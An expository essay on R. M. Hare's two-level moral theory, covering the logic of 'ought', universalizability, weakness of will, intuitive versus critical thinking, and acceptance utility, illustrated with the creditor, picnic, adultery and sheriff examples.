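# R. M. Hare's two levels of moral thinking and the role-taking they require

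## Hare's analysis of the word "ought"

Richard Mervyn Hare (1919–2002) was an English moral philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford. He held that people think about moral questions at two levels. Most of the time they follow principles they learned growing up. When those principles conflict or come into doubt, they must work out an answer from logic and the facts alone. This second kind of thinking requires a person to put himself in the place of everyone his action affects. Hare believed that anyone who did this properly would reach the conclusions of a form of utilitarianism, the family of theories that hold that what a person ought to do depends on how much good results. He claimed to derive this result from the meanings of moral words, above all "ought".

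The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* traces his interest in the subject to the years before the Second World War, when he had to decide what he thought about fighting and felt guilty about living in moderate comfort. He volunteered for the Royal Artillery, was taken prisoner by the Japanese when Singapore fell in February 1942, and was forced to work on the railway from Siam to Burma. After the war he taught at Balliol College for twenty years, held the White's Chair of Moral Philosophy from 1966, and left for the University of Florida in 1983. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, he imagines himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work on the railway. Without appealing to moral intuition, the interpreter describes as fully as he can what will happen to the men, so that the commander sees what he is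 choosing. After that, Hare writes, "I can only leave him to choose". Hare continued to believe that each person has to make his own moral decisions and that there is a rational way of making them.

Hare set out the theory in three books. He intended *The Language of Morals* (1952) as a short introduction to ethics for beginners. It covers imperatives, the word "good" and the word "ought". In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he tried to reconcile the subjectivists, who gave up rationality to keep moral freedom, with the naturalists, who did the reverse. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he used the results of the earlier books to build a full account of moral argument, including his complete treatment of the two levels.

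### Three features of moral judgements

Hare's starting point was emotivism, the view that moral statements express feelings and try to pass them on. Its best-known American defender, Charles Stevenson, analysed "This is good" as "I approve of this; do so as well" (Rønnow-Rasmussen 1993, *Logic, Facts and Representation*). Hare agreed that such a sentence does something other than report a fact, but he thought the emotivists had confused telling someone to do a thing with getting him to do it. "You ought to visit your sick mother" is advice whether or not the son goes. Because advice has content, one can ask what follows from it and what contradicts it, so it has a logic that persuasion as such lacks.

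The first feature Hare found is prescriptivity, meaning that sincere assent to a moral judgement commits one to acting, or wanting others to act, accordingly. Benn, in *R.M. Hare (1919-2002)*, gives the example of someone who says "I ought to give regularly to charity". If he means it, he intends to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains the reasoning. The job of "ought" is to guide conduct, and a judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" A command addressed to oneself, "Let me do this", answers that question, but no description of the world does. So "I ought to do this" must entail "Let me do this", and a person who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out if the time for it is now and he is able to.

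Moral words also have descriptive meaning. Where people share a standard for knives, someone who says "This is a good knife" tells the hearer that it is sharp as well as recommending it. But Hare considered the recommendation primary, and he concluded, like Hume, that no set of purely factual statements entails an "ought".

Every moral decision still depends partly on facts. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) divides a decision into a principle and a statement of what one would in fact be doing. A man who keeps quiet because what he was about to say is false needs both a principle against saying false things and the knowledge that the statement is false.

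Moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes one is committed to the same judgement in every case with the same universal properties, no matter who occupies which position. Someone who tells one person "Do not smoke" is free to say something different to the next, but, as Benn points out, someone who says "You ought not to smoke" is not, unless the next person's situation differs in some relevant way. Similarly, if Ann thinks Fred ought to give money to Oxfam, she has to accept that she ought to give too if she were in exactly Fred's circumstances, with his desires and beliefs. Hare thought that descriptive words work the same way. Someone who calls one postbox red has to call anything else that looks just like it red.

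A universal property, in this sense, is one that a speaker can describe without naming an individual. Owing money and having red hair are universal properties, but being the wife of President Clinton is not. A sentence that uses the word "all" is not necessarily universal in this sense. Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes Hare's example, "All John's sons went to Harrow School between 1932 and 1942". A logician would class this sentence as universal, but Hare does not, because it mentions John, Harrow and two dates.

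Much of Hare's theory depends on the distinction between "universal" and "general", which are easily confused. A principle is universal if it names no individuals, and this is not a matter of degree. A principle is more general the wider the class of acts it covers, and the opposite of general is specific. "Always tell the truth" is more general than "Always give true evidence", which is more general than "Always give true evidence on oath", but all three are equally universal because none of them names anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hare's clarity on this point his "most important non-disputable contribution to philosophy". The distinction means that a person who thinks one particular lie justified, because of a dozen unusual circumstances, can still be acting on a universal principle, though a very long one. Some such principles would be too long to put into words.

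One objection is that a principle that includes every detail of a case seems to apply to that case alone, which would make the demand for universality empty. Hare answered that two distinct things can share all their universal properties, and that imaginary cases count as well as real ones. For any situation, there is at least a possible one that is identical except that the people have changed places.

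Universalizability does not by itself forbid any action, since one can consistently hold that all debtors ought to pay or that none need to. Hare (1988) distinguishes formal questions, which one can settle by looking only at the logical properties of the proposed answers, from questions of substance, and he treats universalizability as formal. The thesis is about consistency, not psychology. People who say "ought" may have no principle in mind, but they cannot consistently refuse to make the same judgement about a matching case. Rønnow-Rasmussen, though sympathetic to much of this, argues that some uses of "ought" are not universalizable. If so, Hare has described one important use of the word, not its whole meaning.

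The remaining feature, overridingness, concerns conflicts between moral principles and principles of other kinds. A dinner guest may hold that it is rude to interrupt her host and also that one ought to warn people of danger. When a pan catches fire while he is telling a story, she interrupts him. She still holds her rule of manners, but the moral principle overrides it. Hare held that the principles a person reaches by full moral reasoning override all others, while the learned principles of everyday life can themselves be overridden. Rønnow-Rasmussen sets this feature aside because it matters less than the other two to Hare's argument for utilitarianism.

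### The creditor and the debtor

In his second book Hare combined prescriptivity and universalizability in a small example that he thought displayed the "bare bones" of moral reasoning. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison until they pay. B would like to do this to A. If he says only "I will put A into prison", there may be nothing to say to him, since a plain statement of intention commits him to nothing about anyone else. But B asks whether he can say that he *ought* to. He then has to reason as follows:

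1. I ought to put A into prison, because he will not pay me what he owes.
2. So anyone in my position ought to put his debtor into prison if the debtor does not pay.
3. C is in that position towards me, so C ought to put me into prison.
4. So: let C put me into prison.

B cannot accept the last line, because he does not want to go to prison. He therefore cannot accept the first line either, since he would then be making opposite judgements about two cases that are alike. Because "ought" is universalizable, his judgement about A commits him to the same judgement about himself. Because it is also prescriptive, that second judgement commits him to a command he would have to want C to obey. The argument requires both features. If "ought" were not universalizable, B could condemn A and exempt himself. If it were not prescriptive, he could agree that C ought to jail him and not mind, since agreeing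 would commit him to nothing.

C makes the example vivid, but Hare said that the argument does not need him. Even if B owes nobody anything, his judgement about A covers every case with the same universal properties, including the imaginary one in which B is the debtor and someone like B is the creditor. So the judgement still entails the conditional command "Let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation", which B probably could not honestly accept. The fact that he will never be in debt would show that he is safe from the consequences of his principle, but not that he accepts them.

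Perry objected in 1976 that B can make his own case practically unique by listing enough details about himself. B might say, for example, that only red-haired creditors born on a Tuesday may jail their debtors. This might work against real cases, because B may never meet another such creditor. But as Rønnow-Rasmussen replies, it fails against imaginary cases, because an imaginary creditor can also have red hair and be born on a Tuesday.

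Hare's test also requires B to ask what should happen to him in A's situation *with A's wishes*. Bernard Shaw joked that one should not do to others as one would have them do to oneself, because their tastes may differ. Under Hare's test, a B who happens to enjoy solitude and plain food cannot use that to justify locking up a man who dreads it. B also needs to know what A's situation would be like. Hare gave the example of someone in Egypt who accepts a cup of coffee without knowing that it will be Turkish coffee, which he has never tasted and will dislike. He understands the words of the offer but does not know what he is asking for. Similarly, a creditor who has no idea what prison would be like for A does not know what he is prescribing.

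Hare likened moral reasoning to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose a hypothesis and try to refute it by its consequences. In morals, a person proposes a principle and refutes it by finding that he cannot want what it requires in some particular case. B has therefore learned only that he cannot say he ought to jail A, which leaves open whether he ought not to. He might conclude that he ought not to, or that jailing A is neither required nor wrong, or he might stop making moral judgements altogether, as an amoralist does. The last two options are compatible with his jailing A. In rare cases, B might sincerely answer that he should go to prison too. Hare called such a person the fanatic, and the fanatic remained a problem for Hare for years.

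### Failing to do what one admits one ought to do

The most common objection to prescriptivity is that people often do not do what they judge they ought to do. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. Hare's first book seems to rule it out, since his account implies that "everyone always does what he thinks he ought to", so long as he is physically and psychologically able. Benn calls Hare's position "eccentrically stretched" and suggests that most philosophers would take the existence of weakness of will as proof that the theory is wrong.

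The complaint also threatens the creditor argument. If a person can sincerely think that something ought to happen without wanting it to, B can accept that C ought to jail him, hope that C will not, and still have A arrested.

Hare had two explanations of the apparent cases. In some, the person cannot do what he thinks he ought. Hare's example is Medea, who is helpless against her own passions, so her failure to act does not count against her sincerity. In others, the person uses "ought" as if in inverted commas. "I know I ought to go to church", from someone who has no intention of going, may mean only that respectable people would say so. Both things happen, but it is hard to believe that they cover every case. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a diner who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when only one is his share. The diner knows he is giving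 in to temptation, perhaps against his principles, yet he does not lose control. Austin remarked that people often yield "with calm and even with finesse". The diner could have stopped, and he need not have been judging himself by other people's standards.

Hare's best argument starts from the oddness of choosing the option one thinks worst. This is plainly odder than thinking a certain stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up a different one, and people who make such a choice usually feel that it needs explaining. If thinking an action best had no special connection with doing it, the choice would be no odder than picking up the other stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weakness of will accepts this point but rejects Hare's conclusion, arguing that an account of "ought" can make the connection with action close without making it unbreakable.

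Hare himself moved some way in that direction. In a 1992 article he acknowledged that different things go wrong in different cases, and that sometimes a person may really be divided, much as Plato thought. In *Moral Thinking* he conceded that saying "I must" while doing the opposite is much odder than saying "I ought", but added that "ought" aspires to the status of "must" and has to be used like it in rigorous moral reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as wavering here between describing ordinary language and tightening it. It also questions whether "You ought to do it" entails "Do it", since "He ought to have got home by now" does not entail that he has got home.

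The concession limits the creditor argument. If only the strict "ought" entails a command, the argument binds B only when he is using the word strictly, and he may say that he was not. Hare replied that someone who changes the meaning of his words changes the question he was asking. B can reach a looser conclusion by using a looser "ought", but he is then no longer asking what he set out to discover, which was whether to jail A, all things considered. This reply works against a B who really wanted to know that, but gives no reason to someone who never had the question in mind.

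### Preferences and kinds of utilitarianism

B is stopped by something he does not want. Hare called wants and aversions alike preferences, and he used the word very broadly, for any wanting of one outcome over another, whether felt or shown in choice. A craving for a cigarette is a preference, and so is a settled plan to give up smoking that involves no particular feeling. Moral convictions count too, since on Hare's view every prescription expresses a preference. This breadth makes the strength of preferences hard to measure, which matters because Hare's mature theory weighs preferences by their strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if one person longs to do something but for no compelling reason never does it, while another does it without any feeling beforehand, there may be no answer to whose preference was stronger.

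That theory is a kind of utilitarianism, and utilitarians disagree about what to assess. Act utilitarianism says that one ought to do whichever available act would have the best results. Rule utilitarianism says that one ought to follow the rules that would have the best results if people in general adopted them. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend move house might find that he could do slightly more good elsewhere. An act utilitarian would compare the results of keeping and breaking this promise, including the friend's disappointment and any loss of trust. A rule utilitarian would ask which rule about promises would serve people best, and would keep the promise if that rule required it.

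Utilitarians also disagree about what makes results good. Older utilitarians thought it was pleasure or happiness. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one ought to do what most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength. The two views have different implications for a machine imagined by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, which gives its user a lifetime of enjoyable illusions. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure has some reason to plug everyone in. Hare thought his own view had an advantage because it can give weight to people's preference not to be plugged in.

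Hare did not begin as a utilitarian. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, traces his move from the early view that there is a rational way of arriving at moral judgements to the much stronger claim that rational agents have to settle moral disputes as utilitarians would. Hare (1972), in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, argues that act utilitarianism, his own theory of "ought" and a rule utilitarianism with sufficiently specific rules are equivalent in practice. A universal rule need not be general. It can be so detailed that it covers only cases exactly like the present one, and the best such rule prescribes the act with the best results in this case. The equivalence fails once the rules have to be general enough for people to learn and remember. Hare wanted people to learn such general rules because he thought that good character depends on them.

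## The intuitive level and the critical level

*Moral Conflicts*, a lecture Hare gave at Utah State University (Hare 1978), starts from a deliberately trivial example. A father has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford, but on the day a lifelong friend and his wife arrive from Australia. They have one afternoon in Oxford and want a tour of the colleges. The father thinks he ought to keep his promise and also ought to show his friend round, but he cannot do both. Hare asks why people in this position feel so sure that they have both duties.

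Hare considers two short answers and rejects both. The first comes from a notice outside a Yorkshire church: "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." This doesn't explain why the father feels bad about his children even when he is sure that he has chosen rightly. The second is that some situations are tragic, and a person in one does wrong whatever he does. Hare thinks this is useless to anyone who has to act, because telling the father that both options are wrong leaves him like "a rat in an insoluble maze". Hare argues instead that the father's two duties come from general principles he learned long ago, and that he needs a different kind of thinking to decide between them.

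### Learned principles

At the intuitive level, a person approaches a situation with a set of prima facie principles, which are fairly general, held with feeling, and able to give way when they conflict. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of *Moral Thinking*, gives the examples "Do not kill," "Tell the truth" and "Keep your promises." The person notices a salient feature of the situation, such as a promise he has made, and applies the principle that covers it without asking whether it is a good one. He then judges what to do, and feels reluctant to break the promise himself or indignant when someone else breaks one.

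People get these principles from their upbringing, from imitating others and from their own past decisions. They can know a principle without being able to put it into words, as with much else they know. Hare thought this training indispensable, but not the distinctively human part of moral education, since one can train a dog in much the same way. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), he imagines an act utilitarian with perfect information bringing up ordinary children. This parent would not teach them to work out the best outcome for every moral question, because they would lack the time, information and self-control to get it right. He would "implant" in them principles that they could not break without great repugnance. He would also teach them his own way of thinking, as far as they could learn it, for use when the principles failed them.

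The principles have to be fairly general, partly because people can learn only so much complexity. They also have to apply to new situations, and since no two situations match in every detail, they must leave most details out. Hare asks anyone who would rather judge each situation entirely afresh to imagine forgetting everything about driving and deciding from scratch at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Munzer adds that simple principles are hard to manipulate for one's own purposes. For example, it is harder to justify a self-serving lie under a rule against lying than under a rule that allows lies when they do more good than harm.

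How simple the principles should be depends on who will use them. Hare thought that most people's principles grow more complex with experience, sometimes too complex for them to state. He also thought that people may come to appreciate the old simple maxims again.

Hare objected strongly to calling such principles rules of thumb. A navigator uses a rule of thumb to save time and thought, and feels no regret when he drops it for a better method. Someone who breaks a promise usually feels bad about it, and Hare wanted him to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mere rule of thumb "a paper shield against temptation".

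### Compunction and remorse

Suppose the father decides that he ought to show his friend the colleges. He will regret that the children miss their picnic, but he would regret that just as much if rain had cancelled it. Remorse comes after an act and includes the thought that one ought not to have done it, so it seems irrational for the father, who thinks he did what he ought. As he breaks the news to the children, he feels what Hare calls compunction, which comes before or during an act. Hare thought that a man who could break a promise to his children without compunction would be not only more rational than most of us but also a worse person.

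Hare's graver examples show this. In the film *The Cruel Sea*, the commander of a small warship must either drop depth charges on an enemy submarine, killing the shipwrecked men in the water, or let it escape to sink more ships. He drops them and is in anguish, and the audience would think worse of him if he were not. In another example, Hare imagines himself crossing back into West Berlin with a young woman in his trunk. If the East German police catch her, they will pressure her to reveal what her father, who has already escaped, has been doing. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, Hare lies. He is certain that he ought to, but he feels guilty as well as afraid.

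Hare attributes his guilt to an aversion to lying that his upbringing gave him and that he cannot abolish merely by deciding to lie on this occasion. Lie detectors depend on this aversion, since the electrical properties of a liar's skin change even if he does not blush. In one sense, a person who feels such guilt thinks he ought not to be lying, because he still holds the principle that condemns it, but all things considered he thinks he ought to lie. Hare sees no contradiction here, because one can keep holding a prima facie principle while allowing that something else overrides it in a particular case. He does not want to be rid of the guilt, because the disposition that troubles him at the border also keeps him honest elsewhere.

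This explains why a decent person feels compunction and why it is good that he does, but it does not show that the feeling is correct in this case. Someone who believes the lie left a real duty undone can say the guilt responds to a wrong that remains, whereas on Hare's account it is a good habit operating where it does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that to feel compunction, the liar must also think that lying is still bad in some significant way, even though its badness does not decide what he should do. In *Moral Thinking*, the only specific change Hare proposes to moral concepts at the intuitive level is to make "ought" overridable. He could have added a concept of this remaining badness, but it would have resembled the concepts of theories he rejected.

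The overridability of everyday principles helps Hare explain weakness of will. If another moral principle can override a principle, so can something that is not moral at all, as when people take what he reluctantly calls a "moral holiday". He says that breaking a promise to avoid disappointing a friend is quite like breaking one to avoid disappointing one's own appetites. Austin's diner, who takes a second portion of ice cream, may hold a prima facie principle against taking more than his share and override it because he wants the ice cream. This is more believable than either of Hare's earlier explanations, but it does not cover a diner who concludes at the critical level that he ought to leave the second portion and then eats it. The old difficulty remains for this diner because Hare still held that critical judgements are both prescriptive and overriding.

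### What critical thinking may use

A person thinking at the critical level starts from the facts, including what everyone affected prefers, and from the logical properties of the moral words. He looks for a prescription that he can accept for every situation exactly like the present one, whichever position he occupies in it. The result may be a judgement about a single case or, when the question is what to teach or what habits to form, a choice of prima facie principle. Hare called this thinking "critical" both because the thinker criticizes everyday principles and because he discriminates between cases that they treat alike.

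Critical thinking may not use moral intuitions as premises, because those intuitions are already in doubt when it begins. The father has strong feelings about promises and friendship, which come from his upbringing and past decisions. He can always ask whether that upbringing was the best he could have had, whether the decisions were right, and whether principles that suited earlier situations suit this one. If he answers by consulting the same feelings, he argues in a circle.

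Hare also criticized the idea of weighing intuitions against one another, or of bringing them into "reflective equilibrium". The American philosopher John Rawls used the second phrase for the result of adjusting general principles and considered judgements to each other until they agree. Hare complained that nobody had explained clearly how to do this. He said that a writer can find a prejudice to support almost any answer if his audience is select enough. In 1978 he remarked that liberal solutions would not suit a book for publication in South Africa or the Soviet Union.

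Munzer replies that Hare does not distinguish crude intuitionism, which accepts people's moral opinions as they are, from refined versions that filter them first. Reflective equilibrium, for example, may require a person to revise or discard some of his convictions. The philosopher M. B. E. Smith would rely only on the moral judgements people would make if they were free of false beliefs, personal interests and cultural bias. Hare's charge of circularity is strong against someone who doubts his whole upbringing and still relies on it, but weaker against someone who doubts only one principle, since he might test it against others he has no present reason to question. Hare could answer that these other principles come from the same upbringing. That is a reason to think they may be mistaken too, but it does not make them worthless as evidence.

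Nobody has to learn a critical principle for use on later occasions, so it can be as specific as the case demands. It can take account of everything relevant about the case, so no relevant fact is left that could justify an exception. This is why Hare could say that critical principles, unlike everyday ones, override all others.

Hare agreed with existentialists and others who insist that no two situations are ever exactly alike. He thought this showed that learned principles are not enough, but not that we should do without them.

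### The picnic at both levels

At the intuitive level, the father applies two principles. One applies because he made a promise, and the other because his friend will be bitterly disappointed. Each clearly implies what he should do, but neither covers both facts, so he cannot tell from them which should override the other.

At the critical level, the father tries to describe the whole situation without naming anyone. His description includes a parent, a promise, some children, an old friend, the friend's wife and the likely consequences of each choice. Hare admits that nobody could complete such a description in practice. The father then asks what he can prescribe for every situation that fits the description, including those in which he is one of the children, the friend or the friend's wife. Hare argues that he will accept only a judgement that does the best, all in all, for all the parties,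 which is also what an act utilitarian would recommend.

Hare supposes that the father may decide in favour of the colleges, but he does not say how much each person minds, so the details here are invented. Suppose that the picnic can take place on Saturday, that the children will be cross for an hour, and that the friend will not be in England again for ten years. The father can then accept that a parent in such a position ought to put off the picnic, a principle far more specific than "Keep your promises". But if he has already put the picnic off twice, and the children are starting to think that his promises mean nothing, he may have to disappoint his friend.

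In either case he still holds the principle that he ought to keep promises. If he breaks this one, he feels compunction, and the next time he makes a promise he will normally keep it without asking again whether he should.

### The archangel and the prole

Hare imagined two beings, each confined to one level, to show how the levels are related. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. He surveys all the properties of a new situation at once, including the consequences of every available action, and frames a prescription that he can accept whatever part he is to play in the situation. He doesn't need learned principles or good habits. Hare named the other being the prole, after the underclass in George Orwell's *1984*. He was tempted to call him "the intuitionist", after the philosophers who treat moral intuitions as the final authority, but thought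 that they might take offence. The prole cannot think critically even when he has the leisure for it, so he has to get his principles from other people.

Hare's names for the critical and the intuitive thinker, "archangel" and "prole," suggest a ruling class and the class it rules, and Hare noted their resemblance to the top and bottom classes of Plato's *Republic*. But he said he did not intend to divide people this way. Everyone has something of both characters, to a degree that varies between people and over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as roles that each person learns to alternate between. A nurse might keep her patients' secrets all week without deliberating, and then, when she has time to reflect, ask herself whether confidentiality should cover a patient who threatens someone else.

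An archangel could find out what he ought to do by critical thinking alone, but a prole could not be sure of finding it out by intuition alone, because his principles might conflict and he could not say why anyone should accept them. Hare said that the right act is whatever the archangel would pronounce right, and that intuitive thinking gives the rest of us a working approximation to it. Someone therefore has to do some critical thinking, or there would be no good reason to hold one set of everyday principles over another. If human beings could not do it, Hare thought, we would have to suppose that God does it for us and reveals the results through our consciences, an idea he associated with the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler.

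### When to think critically

Hare gives three uses for critical thinking. People need it when their principles conflict, and when a case is so unusual that they doubt whether the principles were designed for it, even if none conflict. Its most important use is selecting the principles themselves, which people can do at leisure, long before they have to act on them. If they have chosen well, they will rarely need it for the other two uses. They can never be sure of that in advance, because every new situation differs in some way from earlier ones, and the difference might matter.

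There are also strong reasons for staying at the intuitive level. Critical thinking belongs to "a cool hour", when there is time to investigate the facts and no temptation to plead one's own case. People in a hurry overlook consequences, and people who know too little about the consequences, or about what others want, can reason correctly and still choose the wrong act. People also deceive themselves, which Hare called "cooking" one's thinking. Someone in trouble can easily persuade himself that a lie would do him a great deal of good and others very little harm, when an impartial observer might find that the indirect harm far outweighed the gains. A firm aversion to lying helps protect him from this self-deception.

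For these reasons Hare thought that even a convinced act utilitarian should follow good general principles nearly all the time. Following J. J. C. Smart, he distinguished the right action from the rational one, which is roughly the action most likely to be right given what the agent can know when he chooses. Ordinarily, the rational action is to follow good learned principles, even if this occasionally turns out badly. A good action, meaning what a person of good character would do, may be neither right nor rational. In Hare's example, someone ought, on a very unusual occasion, to let down his closest friend. He could have worked this out, but he cannot bring himself to do it, so he acts wrongly from the best of motives. Hare accepted that a sound upbringing will produce a few such cases, since training people to avoid them would lead them to do wrong in other, more common cases.

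Hare held that how far people should trust their own critical thinking depends on their powers and character, and is not a philosophical question. Anyone who overestimates his own powers and character may end up a fallen archangel. Aristotle advised people to lean away from the vice that tempts them more. Hare said that this vice is rigidity for some people, but for more people, probably including himself, it is being too ready to let principles slip.

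This advice is sensible but hard to follow when it matters most, because the person most likely to slant his reasoning in his own favor is also likely to decide that his case is unusual enough to call for reasoning. Compunction protects him somewhat by making him hesitate before treating his case as an exception, but it does not show whether the case is one.

### How Hare arrived at the distinction

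According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare first presented the two levels in a 1976 paper, but the paper's notes refer readers to passages in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and to a 1972–73 article called "Principles". His first book had already discussed how people learn principles and described a "clairvoyant" with some of the archangel's powers. In the 1976 paper, Hare used the distinction to defend utilitarianism. He called the principles "level-1" and "level-2", and said that most of his earlier writing had been about level 2. By his 1978 lecture he was calling the levels intuitive and critical, and had added the prole to the archangel. Hare (1981) devoted one chapter of *Moral Thinking* to the levels, "Moral Conflicts", and another to the two figures, "The Archangel and the Prole".

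Hare did not claim to have invented the distinction, and described the 1976 paper as "not very original". He credited Rawls's article "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), which separates justifying a practice such as promising from justifying an act that falls under it. Rawls was still defending utilitarianism when he wrote it. Hare also credited the Oxford philosopher Sir David Ross, whose 1930 book made "prima facie duty" a standard term. Ross held that duties such as keeping promises can conflict and give way to one another, but he offered no method for settling the conflicts beyond considered judgement of the particular case. Hare intended the critical level to supply one. His former student Peter Singer, speaking at a memorial service in 2002, named the distinction as one of Hare's three major achievements, according to the biographical page *Richard M. Hare*.

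### Metaethics

Both levels are kinds of thinking about what to do. Munzer notes that *Moral Thinking* also recognizes a separate metaethical level, which concerns the meanings of moral words and the logic of moral reasoning. One metaethical question is whether "ought" entails a command. A person can think either intuitively or critically about a moral question, such as "Ought I to break this promise?" Metaethics provides the rules that critical thinking must follow, but the father also needs to know the facts to work out what to do about the picnic.

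Hare thought the two levels explained a long-running dispute within metaethics. Descriptivists hold that moral words simply describe actions and people. This looks plausible at the intuitive level, because someone brought up to think lying is wrong uses "wrong" almost as if lying were part of its definition. Hare conceded that if all moral thinking were intuitive, some form of descriptivism might be an adequate theory. It fails when people face a serious moral dilemma and disagree about it, because they then have to ask which principles to hold. He concluded that the descriptivists' account of moral thinking was incomplete rather than incorrect.

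Hare lets critical thinking rely on linguistic intuitions but not on moral ones, so people must be able to tell the two apart. A linguistic intuition is, for example, a speaker's sense that it is inconsistent to say one debtor ought to pay and another, exactly like him in every way, need not. Munzer doubts that people can reliably tell which kind they are using, and suspects that even the keenest philosopher would sometimes have trouble. Philosophers have argued for years, for instance, over whether words like "cruel" and "courageous" have moral standards built into their meaning. This difficulty is awkward for Hare, who hoped that most people could think critically at least some of the time. Anyone who mistakes a moral opinion for a fact about language will bring into critical thinking the kind of premise that Hare wanted to keep out.

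## How critical thinking chooses everyday principles

Hare thought that people do more good by following a few sound habits than by calculating the results of every action. LeBon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, calls this paradoxical, since utilitarian reasoning itself advises people not to calculate on each occasion. Hare's claim leaves open which habits people should have. The father with the picnic learned to keep his promises, and it takes critical thinking to determine whether that was the right principle to teach him.

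### Acceptance utility and observance utility

The observance utility of a principle is the good that would result if people did exactly what it says. Its acceptance utility is the good that results when people hold it, taking into account their mistakes in applying it. These can differ widely, because people who sincerely hold a principle may misread their situation or convince themselves that the principle allows what they want to do.

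Hare chose principles by their acceptance utility. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, quotes the standard from *Moral Thinking* that the best principles are those "whose general acceptance in the society in question will do the best" for the interests of its members, considered impartially.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses adultery to illustrate the difference between a principle's observance utility and its acceptance utility. One principle forbids adultery, and another permits it when the marriage is breaking up anyway. If everyone applied both principles perfectly, the one with the exception might do more good, since it would forbid only the affairs that do harm. But people who want to have an affair are good at convincing themselves that the marriage is already over. If enough people do this, the principle with the exception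 has the higher observance utility but the lower acceptance utility. Hare thought that very specific principles tend to do best if people observe them exactly, while fairly general ones tend to do better when people are ignorant and deceive themselves.

Since the principles are for use in the actual world, anyone choosing between them has to ask how often each kind of case occurs. Hare compares the choice to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. In some collisions a belt makes things worse, such as when it traps an unconscious driver in a burning car from which he would otherwise have been thrown clear. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, it is still rational to wear one. But the rare harms could outweigh the usual benefits if they were far greater, so Hare's general rule is to weigh each effect by both its size and its probability.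 He thought that novelists had done damage by ignoring probability. D. H. Lawrence could make it seem common for fidelity in marriage to lead to misery, and readers concluded that they should give up the principle of fidelity without asking how common such marriages were.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 married people are each tempted to have an affair. In five cases the marriage really is over, and the affair would do 10 units more good than harm. Under a strict principle against adultery, nobody has an affair and the total is zero. Under a looser principle that permits adultery when a marriage is failing, these five people have affairs, but so do ten others who wrongly decide that the exception covers them, and each of those ten affairs does 20 units more harm than good.

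If people observed the looser principle perfectly, it would gain 5 × 10 = 50 units. As they actually hold it, it gains the same 50 but loses 10 × 20 = 200, so it is 150 units worse than the strict principle.

The looser principle breaks even when the wrong claims do 50 units of harm in total. At 20 units each, it produces a net gain of 10 units with two wrong claims and a net loss of 10 with three. With ten wrong claims, it breaks even only if each does 5 units of harm instead of 20, or if each genuine exception is worth 40 units instead of 10.

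A principle with a clearer exception might do better than either of these. Suppose a third principle permits an affair only after the couple have legally separated. It misses two of the five genuine exceptions, but its exception is much harder to abuse, and only one person wrongly claims it.

| Principle | Genuine exceptions used | Wrong claims | Total if observed perfectly | Total as actually held |
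|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adultery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No adultery unless the marriage is failing | 5 | 10 | +50 | −150 |
| No adultery unless the couple have legally separated | 3 | 1 | +30 | +10 |

So Hare's procedure does not always favour the simplest principle. The figures also make the strict principle look better than it is, because they leave out people who break it. If eight people have harmful affairs despite it, its total is −160, slightly worse than the looser principle's −150. A parent deciding what to teach has to compare how people would really behave under each principle.

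In his lecture Hare also describes the best set of principles as the one whose acceptance brings people's actions closest to what they would do if they could think critically all the time. He adds that a Kantian could use the same test, with Kant's categorical imperative in place of utility. The test agrees with acceptance utility only if "closest" takes into account how much each mistake matters. In the example, if each wrong claim did only 2 units of harm, the looser principle would do 30 units more good than the strict one, even though it would lead to ten mistakes and the strict one to only five missed opportunities.

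Whether the looser principle does better than the strict one depends on whether two or three people in a hundred abuse it, and nobody has such figures for marriage. J. L. Mackie, an Oxford philosopher who taught seminars with Hare, raised this kind of difficulty in an essay in *Utility and Rights* (Frey, 1984). He argued that people cannot take the all-seeing point of view that Hare's critical thinking requires, and that trying to would produce "only guesswork". Mackie wanted critical thinking to start instead from basic rights for everyone. He thought it easier to tell whether a local arrangement respects the rights of the people it affects than whether it maximizes the satisfaction of everybody's preferences, present and future.

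The difficulty is less serious when one principle is much better than its rivals. No one needs statistics to see that people would be worse off if everyone felt free to kill anyone they judged dangerous. The difficulty is more serious for principles that people dispute, including those about sex and marriage. Hare said in his lecture that he had an opinion about which principle of marital fidelity a more rational calculation would support, but he did not say what it was.

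### The sheriff

Critics of utilitarianism often describe a sheriff facing a mob that is about to lynch several suspects. He can prevent this by having one man hanged for the crime, though he knows the man is innocent. If nobody finds out, the hanging saves lives. An act utilitarian apparently has to approve of it, and most people find that appalling.

Under Hare's procedure, we first ask which principle sheriffs should hold. A real sheriff can hardly be certain that the man is innocent, that the mob will go home satisfied and that no deputy will ever talk. Most sheriffs who believed all three would be wrong about at least one. If the town found out, people would also lose much of the protection that courts give them. A principle that allowed officials to frame people whenever it would do more good would therefore have a low acceptance utility, for much the same reason as the looser principle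 about adultery. A critical thinker would recommend raising sheriffs to be people who could never seriously consider framing someone.

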